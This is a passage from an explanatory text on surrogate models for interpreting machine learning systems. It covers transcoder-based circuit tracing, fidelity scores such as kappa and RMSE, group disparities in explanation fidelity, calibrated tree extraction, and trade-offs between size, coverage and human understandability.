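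The assumption of hierarchy can also fail, and the trees did worse in simulations with a few important interactions but no hierarchy. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that a formula with 200 terms is hard to read even if it is faithful.

The parts can also be attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. In another experiment, Butler and colleagues switched off random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and fitted a surrogate to the model's accuracy on history questions. The model stayed more accurate when they used this surrogate to choose which heads to remove than when they used a Lasso. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in the later layers.

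### Replacing layers with readable parts

A deletion surrogate shows which inputs matter but not what the model does with them. To study the steps between input and output, researchers can build surrogates for individual layers. This requires access to the network's weights and internal values, so the model can't be treated as a black box.

Most language models alternate between attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. The units of an MLP are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way around this. A transcoder is a wider layer that is trained to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input, while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. Researchers call these units features, and many of them respond to something recognisable,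 such as the word "digital".

At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\,\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\,(\text{penalty for active features}),$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the transcoder's copy. As in LIME's objective, the first part measures mismatch and the second measures complexity. But this surrogate isn't small. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. It is simple only in the sense that an average of 88 were active at each token.

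Replacing every MLP with its copy, while keeping the attention layers, gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer model's replacement on text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes many tokens that are easy to predict. The mismatches occur partly because errors build up. Once one layer's copy is slightly wrong, the next copy receives an input unlike those in its training data.

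Training also takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. But the transcoder has to be trained only once per model and can then explain any number of prompts. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since collaborated on replications and extensions, according to the interpretability site Neuronpedia.

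### What the error terms do

A replacement model can't explain the original if it gives a different answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's copy as a constant, which preserves the original MLP outputs, as the interpretability company Goodfire explains in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. They also fix the scaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine where each position gets its information, at their values for that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, and the effects of features on each other become simple enough to draw as a graph.

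The match is guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the explanation is right. The credit score shows why. For the refused applicant at (0.5, −0.8), the surrogate $g=x_1$ predicts 0.5 when the true score is −0.3. Adding an error term of −0.8 gives

$$g=x_1-0.8,$$

which is exactly right for this applicant. But if income rises to 0.6, the corrected surrogate predicts −0.2, while the true score falls to −0.36. The error term has fixed the prediction without fixing the slope.

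In the graph, error terms appear as nodes that influence other nodes but are unexplained. Their share of the influence indicates how much the explanation is missing. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the words. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model had refused.

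Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, picked "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had identified that option as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns.

### Testing the account on the original model

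Researchers test whether the original model works the way the graph suggests by changing a feature inside that model and observing the result. Ameisen and colleagues did this while Haiku was adding 36 and 59. The graph showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, which combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is roughly the right size but ends in the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, which ends in the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports two separate paths more than it supports any exact account of how they combine.

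Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. This figure overstates how well the graph matches the model. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly certain to match the graph, so only the later effects really test it. The researchers also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, rather than to zero, before the output changed noticeably.

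A broader test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compare the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders predicted the same next token as the original more often but did slightly worse on this test. Choosing a transcoder by next-token agreement alone could therefore favour one that explains the model's internal steps less well.

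Part of the reason may be the penalty for active features. Suppose the original model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A faithful copy needs a feature for each step, but a cross-layer transcoder can use one early feature for A to write both outputs directly, which usually incurs a smaller penalty. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true steps are known. The transcoder reproduced the behaviour but turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. In real language models, preliminary evidence suggests that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply very different explanations of the same behaviour. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. The shorter graph is easier to read, but an analyst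 who wants to know how many steps the model takes should compare both graphs and test the steps on which they differ in the original model.

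## Measuring fidelity

The choice of score can decide which surrogate looks best. Larger transcoders, for example, matched more of the original model's next tokens but did slightly worse at predicting the effects of changes inside it. For surrogates of a black box, the following procedure avoids the most common mistakes:

1. State which inputs the surrogate should cover, such as last month's applications, and draw the test inputs from them.
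2. Keep the test inputs out of the fitting, and out of any choice of tree size or kernel width.
3. Choose a score that suits the output and the reader's question.
4. Give a trivial surrogate, such as one that always returns the same answer, the same test.
5. Calculate the score separately for each group of people and each region of inputs that matters.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested surrogates on cases that were new to both the surrogate and the black box. It split each dataset four ways: 50% for training the black box, 30% for fitting the surrogate, 10% for choosing the surrogate's settings and 10% for the final test.

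### When most cases get the same answer

Suppose a bank's black box flags 100 of 1,000 customers for a fraud check. A surrogate that never flags anyone agrees with the black box on 900 customers, or 90%. A second surrogate flags 80 customers, 60 of whom the black box also flags.

| | Black box flags | Black box does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate flags | 60 | 20 |
| Surrogate does not flag | 40 | 880 |

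The second surrogate agrees with the black box on 940 customers. Its 94% sounds impressive but is only four points better than a surrogate that ignores its input. Two other scores make the weakness easier to see. F1 leaves out the customers whom neither model flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{flagged by both}}{\text{flagged by } g+\text{flagged by } f}=\frac{2\times 60}{80+100}=0.67.$$

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two models with these flagging rates would reach by chance. Both would flag a customer 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8% of the time and neither would 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8% of the time, so chance agreement is 83.6%:

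$$\kappa=\frac{\text{agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}=\frac{0.94-0.836}{1-0.836}=0.63.$$

The surrogate that never flags anyone scores 0 on both. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* required a kappa of at least 0.8, so the second surrogate would not meet that threshold despite its 94%.

F1 can also mislead, because it depends on which class the analyst treats as positive. If the analyst computes it for the customers who are not flagged, the same surrogate scores 0.97. Kappa is the same whichever class is positive. Publishing the four counts in the table is safest, because readers can use them to compute any of these scores.

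A very small model is often a more informative baseline than a constant answer, which is the easiest to beat. In the credit example, the four-leaf tree that CART fitted to the scores matches 75% of the lender's decisions, but so does a tree with a single cut on income. The extra leaves doubled R-squared but didn't help explain the decisions.

### Numerical outputs

When the outputs are numbers, the usual alternatives to R-squared are the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in the same units as the output, and the rank correlation. To compute the rank correlation, the analyst ranks each model's outputs from lowest to highest and correlates the two sets of ranks. For example, if a black box predicts the costs of five insurance claims as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 thousand euros, those predictions get the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

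| Surrogate's predictions | RMSE | R-squared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 20 | 5.1 | −1.6 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 10 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.2 | 0 | undefined |

The first surrogate would suit someone who only needs to know which claims to inspect first, though it doubles every cost. The second reverses the order of the four small claims, but still has a fairly high R-squared because it matches the one large claim, which accounts for most of the variance.

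RMSE and R-squared always rank surrogates in the same order on a fixed set of inputs, but they can disagree when the inputs change. The surrogate $g=x_1$ has an RMSE of 0.67 when applicants fill the whole square and 0.69 when their income and history stay within 0.5 of each other. Its R-squared, however, drops from 0.43 to 0.09, partly because the scores vary less among the second set of applicants. An analyst who compares two groups or two neighbourhoods should therefore report both measures.

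An RMSE is hard to interpret without knowing how much the complex model's outputs vary. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, the hinge-based HF-LIME had an RMSE of 0.060 for a random forest on diabetes data at a kernel width of 4. If the forest's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 in that neighbourhood, R-squared is 0.96. If the standard deviation is 0.07, R-squared is 0.27, and predicting a constant would be almost as accurate as using the surrogate.

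### Groups and regions

Suppose 900 of the bank's customers were born in the country and 100 were born abroad. The following breakdown is consistent with the totals above.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the black box | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Flagged by the surrogate | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Flagged by both | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Agreement | 97% | 67% | 94% |
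| Agreement of a surrogate that never flags | 93% | 60% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The surrogate describes the black box well for most customers but badly for those born abroad. That group has only 100 people, so its 67% fidelity has a margin of error of about nine points, which is far too small to explain a 30-point difference.

The overall figure also doesn't show how differently each model treats customers born abroad and other customers. The black box flags 40% of the customers born abroad and 6.7% of the others, a gap of 33.3 percentage points. The surrogate flags 13% and 7.4%, a gap of 5.6 points. An auditor who examined only the surrogate would greatly underestimate the disparity.

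Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two gaps equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups. Here the surrogate flags 27 percentage points too few customers in one group and 0.8 too many in the other, which accounts for the missing 27.8 points. These errors are signed, so equal agreement rates in the two groups don't guarantee that the gaps match. If the surrogate wrongly flags 10% of one group and wrongly leaves 10% of the other unflagged, it agrees with the black box on 90% of each group but shifts the gap by 20 points.

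Fidelity also needs to be checked separately in different regions of the input, even when no demographic group is involved. The surrogate $g=x_1$ matches 75% of the lender's decisions overall, but it matches all of them for applicants with a history above −0.5 and none for applicants below it.

### Measured gaps between demographic groups

Balagopalan and colleagues measured such gaps between men and women or between racial groups on four datasets. The black boxes did not receive sex or race as an input. The table shows the average difference in agreement between groups, in percentage points, for neural networks.

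| What the network predicts | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | sex | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | race (five groups) | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | sex | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | race (two groups) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

For the bar exam, LIME's agreement with the black box was 21.4 points lower in the worst-served group than the overall average. When the black box was a logistic regression, no average difference exceeded 4.5 points, probably because simple surrogates can copy a nearly linear model almost equally well for every group.

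The larger group can have the worse explanations. On the income data, LIME's agreement in the worse group was 6.9 points below average and 20.6 points below the other group. With two groups, those figures are only possible if the worse group makes up about two thirds of the people, as men do in this dataset.

A gap in agreement can arise partly because the black box gives nearly everyone in one group the same answer, which makes its answers for that group easy to copy. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore also used the AUROC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random case from the black box's positive class above a random case from its negative class. By this measure, LIME's gap on the income data was only 3.0 points. The two gaps can move in opposite directions. When the researchers trained a network for the bar exam to treat racial groups more equally, the tree's gap in agreement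 fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, while its gap in AUROC rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

Attempts to close the gaps had mixed results. Refitting LIME with more weight on the queries it got wrong narrowed the AUROC gap for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Growing trees on equal numbers of cases from each group made little consistent difference.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for the causes of these disparities in simulated data, where they could change one factor at a time. Having few training cases from one group mattered little, as LIME's agreement with the model differed between the groups by at most 1.6 points. The largest gaps appeared when the same feature affected the outcome differently in the two groups. In the most extreme version, the gap reached 27.6 points for one neural network but stayed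 below one point for logistic regression.

On the income data, their neural networks had gaps of about 7 to 8 points, compared with 20.6 points in the earlier study. The two teams used different networks and LIME settings, so neither figure is a fixed property of LIME or the dataset, and an analyst has to measure the gap for the model at hand. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also examines differences between groups in the quality of local explanations, which supports making this check routine.

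### Scoring a local surrogate

LIME's software scores a surrogate on the same weighted queries that it used for the fit. With few queries, this score can greatly overstate the surrogate's fidelity. If there are 50 queries and 50 parameters to fit, least squares normally reproduces every output, and R-squared is 1 whatever $f$ is. Fresh queries solve this problem, but they still come from a neighbourhood that the method defines.

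Real cases may lie outside that neighbourhood. Take the refused applicant at (0.5, −0.8) and the local surrogate $g=0.8-0.6x_1+1.0x_2$. On queries with a kernel width of 0.1, its R-squared is 0.97. Now suppose that the four most similar applicants in the lender's files are these:

| Income | Credit history | True score | Local surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.18 | −0.34 |
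| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

On these four people, R-squared is −1.3, so predicting their average score for each of them would be more accurate. The surrogate also predicts a refusal for the last applicant, whom the lender approves. Both R-squared scores are correct, because the formula closely describes the effect of small changes to the refused applicant's own figures but can't explain how the lender treats similar customers.

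This problem grows with the number of features. If ten independent features each run from −1 to 1, the nearest of 10,000 real applicants to someone in the middle is typically 0.7 away, while queries with a kernel width of 0.1 are typically only 0.3 away. The analyst should score the surrogate on both fresh queries and real neighbours, and report how far away those neighbours are. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses real neighbours for its regularity measure but only artificial inputs for its fidelity score.

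A score computed only at the explained case is weaker still. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) reports a fidelity of 1.00 for SHAP explanations of a network that detects faults in power lines, and concludes that the explanations are faithful. The score compares each prediction with the intercept plus the sum of the SHAP values, but SHAP makes these equal by design. Swapping the refused applicant's two SHAP values, +0.1 for income and −0.4 for history, would give the same total and therefore the same perfect fidelity.

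For the same reason, Balagopalan and colleagues found no gaps between groups for SHAP until they limited the number of features in the explanation. They also scored LIME only at the explained case, so its gaps measure differences in how often it reproduced the prediction for each group, not whether its coefficients were right.

### Tests that go beyond matching outputs

An analyst who already knows how a model works can check an explanation against that knowledge. In the best-known test, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that simple text classifiers had used, but the score didn't count irrelevant words or wrong coefficient signs as errors. An explanation that listed ten words, including all three that the model used, would score 100% even though only 30% of its words were right. A stricter test would check for both kinds of error. Even then, success on a transparent model may not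 carry over to a complex one, where interactions are often stronger and the correct explanation isn't known.

Deletion tests work on any black box. The analyst removes the features that the explanation names as important and runs $f$ again. The drop in predicted probability measures comprehensiveness, and a large drop is good. The analyst also runs $f$ with only the named features. The drop then measures sufficiency, and a small drop is good.

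For the review "not bad", the classifier's probability is 0.9 with both words and 0.3 if either or both are removed. An explanation that names only "not" passes the test of removing the named words, because the probability falls by 0.6. It fails the test of keeping only the named words, because the probability again falls by 0.6, which shows that "not" isn't enough on its own. An explanation that names both words passes both tests.

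The two tests can also mislead. Removing one of two redundant sentences leaves the prediction unchanged, even if the model relies on whichever is left. Text with missing words may also be unlike anything the model saw in training, so a drop can be due more to the unusual input than to the importance of the missing words. Removing the same number of random words gives a baseline. "Soft" versions of the tests make the input less unusual by masking part of each word's embedding in proportion to the word's importance.

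*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations for inputs about men and women, using both versions along with measures of complexity and sensitivity. It tested six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on five small language models. The scores differed significantly between the genders in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, and the difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations in 54.8%. In the deletion tests, which gender's explanations scored higher depended more on the model than on the explanation method.

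These percentages are hard to generalise from. In two of the four datasets, the model's task was to identify the gender in a sentence, so a difference between genders could be a difference between the model's two output classes. The results also depended on the type of deletion. On defendants' records converted to text, 63% of runs showed a significant gender difference under ordinary deletion, but fewer than 40% did under soft deletion.

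### Estimating where a tree agrees with its black box

A user who wants to explain a single case needs to know whether the surrogate is reliable for that case. Trees make this easier because each leaf can have its own fidelity estimate. In CART's four-leaf tree for the credit score, the two leaves for long histories match all of the lender's decisions, but the two for short histories match only half. The refused applicant is in one of the short-history leaves, so the tree does not reliably explain that refusal.

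The share of a leaf's training inputs to which $f$ gave the majority label usually overestimates the leaf's fidelity, because the fitting algorithm chose the tree's splits to make those inputs agree. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, correct this estimate with a separate calibration set. They train $f$ on two thirds of the training data, fit a tree to its predictions, and use the remaining third to measure how often $f$ gives each label at each level of the tree's estimate.

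Venn-Abers prediction returns an interval instead of a single number. It adds the new case to the calibration set twice, once with each possible label, and each time fits a curve that never falls as the tree's estimate rises. Suppose 20 calibration cases reach a leaf, the black box approves 17 of them, and the curve gives the leaf its own value. Counting the new case as a refusal gives 17/21, or 81%, and counting it as an approval gives 18/21, or 86%. With 170 approvals among 200 calibration cases, the interval would be only 84.6% to 85.1%. The user can therefore tell from the width when an estimate rests on few cases.

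Johansson and colleagues check the estimates by sorting them into five bins and comparing the average estimate in each bin with how often the tree actually agrees with the black box. If the estimates in a bin average 95% but the tree agrees on only 85% of those cases, the calibration error for that bin is 10 percentage points. They report well-calibrated estimates across 25 public datasets.

They also applied the method to a neural network that predicts whether a molecule blocks CYP2C19, an enzyme that breaks down drugs in the body. The network was right on 76.4% of molecules and the extracted tree on 71.8%. Some leaves had high fidelity estimates with narrow intervals, while the estimates for others were very uncertain. A chemist could use the tree to understand predictions in the first group, and drop candidates whose predictions the tree can't reliably explain.

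Calibration requires only the black box's labels, so an analyst with fresh inputs doesn't have to hold back any of the black box's training data. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the calibration set. It also applies only to averages, so a leaf with a well-calibrated estimate of 95% may still have much lower fidelity for a small group within it, and the analyst should also compare groups inside the large leaves.

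## Trading fidelity against size and coverage

A surrogate's fidelity, complexity and coverage trade off against each other. If some leaves of a surrogate tree have low fidelity, an analyst can grow the tree further, but a larger tree is harder to read. The analyst can instead stop using the tree for the cases that reach those leaves, but those cases then go unexplained.

A surrogate is on the Pareto frontier if no other surrogate beats it on fidelity, size or coverage without doing worse on another of the three. CART's four-leaf tree for the credit score is not on the frontier when fidelity is measured by R-squared, because the four-leaf tree that cuts history first has a higher R-squared with the same size and coverage. It isn't on the frontier when fidelity is measured by matching decisions either, because a two-leaf tree with a single cut on income matches just as many. The frontier still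 depends on the fidelity measure, since the tree that cuts history first matches fewer decisions than either of the others.

### What narrower coverage achieves

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, analysed how the trade-off between fidelity and size changes as a surrogate becomes more local. Their global surrogate, a tree with seven leaves, matches a toy black box on 92% of a grid of inputs. If the tree only has to cover part of the grid, they argue, seven leaves could do at least as well, or fewer leaves could reach the same 92%. A small region usually contains less of the boundary between the classes, and that piece is often nearly straight.

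In one set of experiments, inputs were drawn uniformly from balls of different sizes around one case. When a logistic regression was fitted to a neural network, agreement between the two rose as the ball shrank, and one of the regression's coefficients changed from positive to negative. On diabetes data, smaller balls generally allowed higher agreement with fewer non-zero coefficients. The experiments illustrate the argument more than they test it, since most used toy data and followed a single case.

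The analyst can set limits on any two of fidelity, size and coverage, and optimise the third. LIME, for example, fixes the neighbourhood and the surrogate's length and optimises fidelity. Someone who needs 95% agreement with the complex model could instead look for the widest region in which a formula of a given length achieves it.

For the refused credit applicant at (0.5, −0.8), the local end of the frontier is easy to calculate. Let $u$ and $v$ be the differences in income and history from this applicant. The score is then

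$$f=-0.3-0.6u+1.0v+2uv.$$

In a square centred on the applicant, the best linear surrogate keeps everything except the last term. If the square extends a distance $h$ in each direction,

$$R^2=\frac{1.36h^2/3}{1.36h^2/3+4h^4/9}=\frac{1}{1+0.98h^2}.$$

The table compares two such squares with global surrogates from earlier sections.

| Surrogate | Linear formulas | Coverage | R-squared | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
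| $g=x_1$ | 1 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Split on history at 0 | 2 | 100% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Eight bands of history | 8 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.083 |
| Square with $h=0.2$ | 1 | 4% | 0.96 | 0.027 |
| Square with $h=0.1$ | 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.007 |

An R-squared of 0.99 thus takes eight formulas to cover all applicants, or one to cover the 1% in the small square. Errors in the small square are about twelve times smaller than those of the eight bands, because scores vary much less there. Matching everyone's score that closely would take 100 formulas, one for each of 100 small squares or 100 bands of history.

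Narrowing the coverage sometimes lowers R-squared. For an applicant at (0, −0.5), the slopes for income and history are both zero, so only the term $2uv$ is left. The best linear surrogate in any square centred there is a constant with an R-squared of 0, compared with 0.43 for the global surrogate. Narrowing can never increase a surrogate's largest error, because a surrogate that is never wrong by more than 0.1 in a region is never wrong by more than 0.1 in any part of it.

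The shape of the region matters as well as its size. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest replacing the ball with an ellipsoid, which can be wider for some features than for others. Suppose the region covers applicants with incomes from 0.4 to 0.6 and any length of history. The best linear surrogate is $g=x_1+x_2$, which has an R-squared of 0.987 and covers 10% of applicants. Both figures are higher than those for the square with $h=0.2$, but the surrogate's income coefficient is +1, while the true slope for the refused applicant is −0.6. Incomes vary so little in this region that getting their effect wrong hardly lowers R-squared. The square is therefore the better choice for advising this applicant about income, even though it is not on the frontier.

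Local coverage shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. For ten independent features, a box with $h=0.2$ covers about one in ten million applicants.

### Trees that equal an ensemble exactly

A surrogate can have perfect fidelity and full coverage if its size isn't limited. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) build the smallest single decision tree that gives the same class as a tree ensemble on every possible input. Their method uses the ensemble's internal thresholds, so it doesn't work on a black box.

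The thresholds divide the inputs into boxes called cells, and the ensemble's prediction is the same throughout each cell. The algorithm finds the smallest depth $\Phi$ of an exact tree for any region $R$ made of neighbouring cells. If all the cells in the region have the same class, the depth is 0. Otherwise it is

$$\Phi(R)=\min_{\text{cuts}}\big(1+\max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\,\Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}\big),$$

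where the cut divides $R$ into two smaller regions. For the lender's decisions, the only thresholds needed are 0 for income and −0.5 for history, which gives four cells. Either cut leaves approvals and refusals on both sides, so each side needs another cut and the smallest depth is 2.

The algorithm stores the answer for each region because the same region comes up many times. Eight features with nine thresholds each give 100 million cells and about 84 trillion possible regions. The algorithm can skip most of these regions. If the left side of a cut needs at least as deep a tree as the right side, moving the cut further right can't help, because a larger left side never needs a shallower tree.

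Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every ensemble. Even checking whether a given tree always makes the same predictions as a given ensemble is NP-hard. The smallest tree's depth can be as large as the sum of the depths of the ensemble's trees, though it was much smaller in their experiments.

Each random forest tested had ten trees with a depth of at most three. The table gives averages over ten forests for each dataset. The pruned trees come from the exact trees with the smallest depth.

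| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Exact tree with smallest depth | After pruning | Accuracy of forest and pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 | 95.3%, 94.6% |
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 | 66.0%, 66.0% |
| FICO credit | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 | 69.7%, 69.7% |
| Pulsar signals | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 | 97.7%, 97.7% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 | 74.6%, 75.0% |
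| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 | 79.0%, 79.0% |

For three of the datasets, the exact tree has more leaves than the whole forest even when the algorithm minimises leaves. Many of these leaves cover inputs that don't occur in the data. Pruning removes any split that has no training cases on one side. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case, but not necessarily on new ones. Pruning hardly changed accuracy, except for a drop of 0.7 percentage points on breast cancer. Accuracy doesn't show how many predictions changed, though, because newly correct predictions can offset newly wrong ones. For pulsar signals, the exact tree with the fewest leaves was slightly smaller than the pruned tree.

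These forests were also much smaller than many used in practice. Minimising leaves took an average of 23 minutes for the breast cancer forests, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version took about one second and still guaranteed exact trees, but those trees had 48% more leaves.

Local surrogates can be exact too. When LIME explains an image with 11 superpixels, there are only 2,048 versions of the image to match, and a tree with one leaf for each version would reproduce them all. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) shows that a shallow regression tree can have perfect fidelity under certain conditions. Its example also shows why a tree may suit images better than a linear formula. A network gave a picture an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. LIME gave the two most important superpixels coefficients of 0.41 and 0.33, but the probability was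 77% with only the first visible, and revealing the second as well raised it only to 81%.

### Exact matches on plausible inputs

An analyst can also require an exact match only on plausible inputs from the start, instead of pruning afterwards. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) does this for a related problem, removing trees from an ensemble without changing its predictions. It estimates how plausible each input is, then uses held-out inputs to set a threshold that at least a chosen share of new inputs from the same population will meet. The smaller ensemble is guaranteed to agree with the original on at least that share.

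Yajima and Matsui compared this with *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024), a method that preserves the prediction for every possible input. That includes contradictory inputs, such as a defendant in the COMPAS data with both no prior offences and more than three. On a diabetes dataset, the method removed only 17% of 30 trees. Yajima and Matsui removed 23% when they guaranteed the same prediction for 95% of new inputs, and 55% when they guaranteed it for 20%. Even with the 20% guarantee, the predictions matched on 98.3% of test cases.

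Across 12 datasets, lowering the guaranteed coverage from 95% to 20% raised the share of trees removed from 44.6% to 67.8%, while average fidelity fell only from 99.96% to 99.15%. About ten trees still remained to be read together, and the method removed fewer when the trees were deeper.

A simple model with partial coverage can also make the decisions for the inputs it covers. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models that send an input to a rule list if it falls in a chosen region and to the black box otherwise. The rules determine the decisions for the inputs they handle, so there is no fidelity to a black box to measure for those inputs. The analyst instead chooses how much accuracy to give up to get readable explanations for more cases.

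### What people can follow

The number of nodes is easy to count but only a rough guide to how well people can understand a model. Bastani and colleagues tested people's understanding with 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning. For the diabetes forest, the students answered five questions about a 31-node tree and similar questions about a shorter rule list, a series of if-then rules in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones failed. For the controller that balances a pole on a cart, they answered three questions about a 15-node tree and a decision set, which is an unordered collection of rules.

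Some questions asked what the surrogate predicted for a certain patient. Another asked which group of patients a stop-smoking programme should target, so the students had to find where smoking affected the prediction. They answered more accurately with the diabetes tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), although the tree was much larger. On a question that required them to find the part of the surrogate relevant to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. For the pole-balancing controller, the difference in accuracy between the tree and the decision set was not statistically significant.

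A plausible reason is that a reader of the tree can follow one path and ignore the rest, while someone reading the sixth rule in a list must remember that the first five failed. Size is therefore a poor way to compare different kinds of surrogate. The study doesn't show how large a tree can get before people struggle, because the students saw only one size of tree for each task. They also had more training than most people who receive explanations.

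*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports six experiments, with 100 people each, that varied the length of the explanation, the number of new concepts it introduced and how often it repeated a variable. A node count reflects only some of these differences. According to *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), earlier work found that more complex rules in a clinical setting led to longer response times and lower satisfaction. The 2023 study started with a tree of 19 leaves but used smaller trees with participants, including ones with eight and nine nodes in the harder scenarios.

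*ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to predict which move a decision tree would make in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and recorded their accuracy, response time and trust. The study is a useful test of whether people can apply a tree, but it used only one, so it can't show how understanding changes with the tree's size.

Without better evidence, researchers often use rules of thumb to limit size. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites five to nine conditions as a suggested limit for a single explanation. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) allows up to 32 rules with at most five conditions each, which corresponds to a tree of depth five. The pruned trees of Vidal and colleagues had average depths between 5.1 and 9.4, all above that depth of five.

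A tree can also be too small to be useful. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees for classifying mushrooms. One checks only whether the mushroom has an odour, so it is easy to follow but reveals very little about the network. The other requires about six checks on average and shows which combinations of features lead to each prediction.

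### Choosing a size

The following procedure makes the choice of size explicit:

1. Decide which inputs the surrogate must cover, and keep them the same for every size.
2. Fit surrogates of increasing size, several times each with new queries, and plot their fidelity on held-out inputs against their size.
3. Find the point where the curve flattens, so that a larger surrogate adds no more than the variation between repeated fits. Then check that more queries don't move this point, since a shortage of data in the deeper nodes can make the curve flatten too early.
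4. Ask a few of the intended readers to predict the surrogate's output for new cases. If they can't, choose a smaller surrogate or narrow its coverage.
5. Measure the remaining disagreement on inputs that played no part in the choice, and report how large it is and which cases it affects.

Here is the second step for the credit score, using equal bands of history with a linear formula in each.

| Bands | R-squared | Decisions matched |
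|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 95% |

R-squared improves little beyond three bands, but the surrogate needs four to match every decision. With five, it matches fewer decisions because no boundary falls at −0.5, where the effect of income reverses. The analyst should therefore plot both R-squared and decision agreement, and try unequal bands. The earlier three-leaf tree, which splits history at −0.5 and 0, has a slightly lower R-squared than three equal bands (0.91 against 0.94) but matches every decision.

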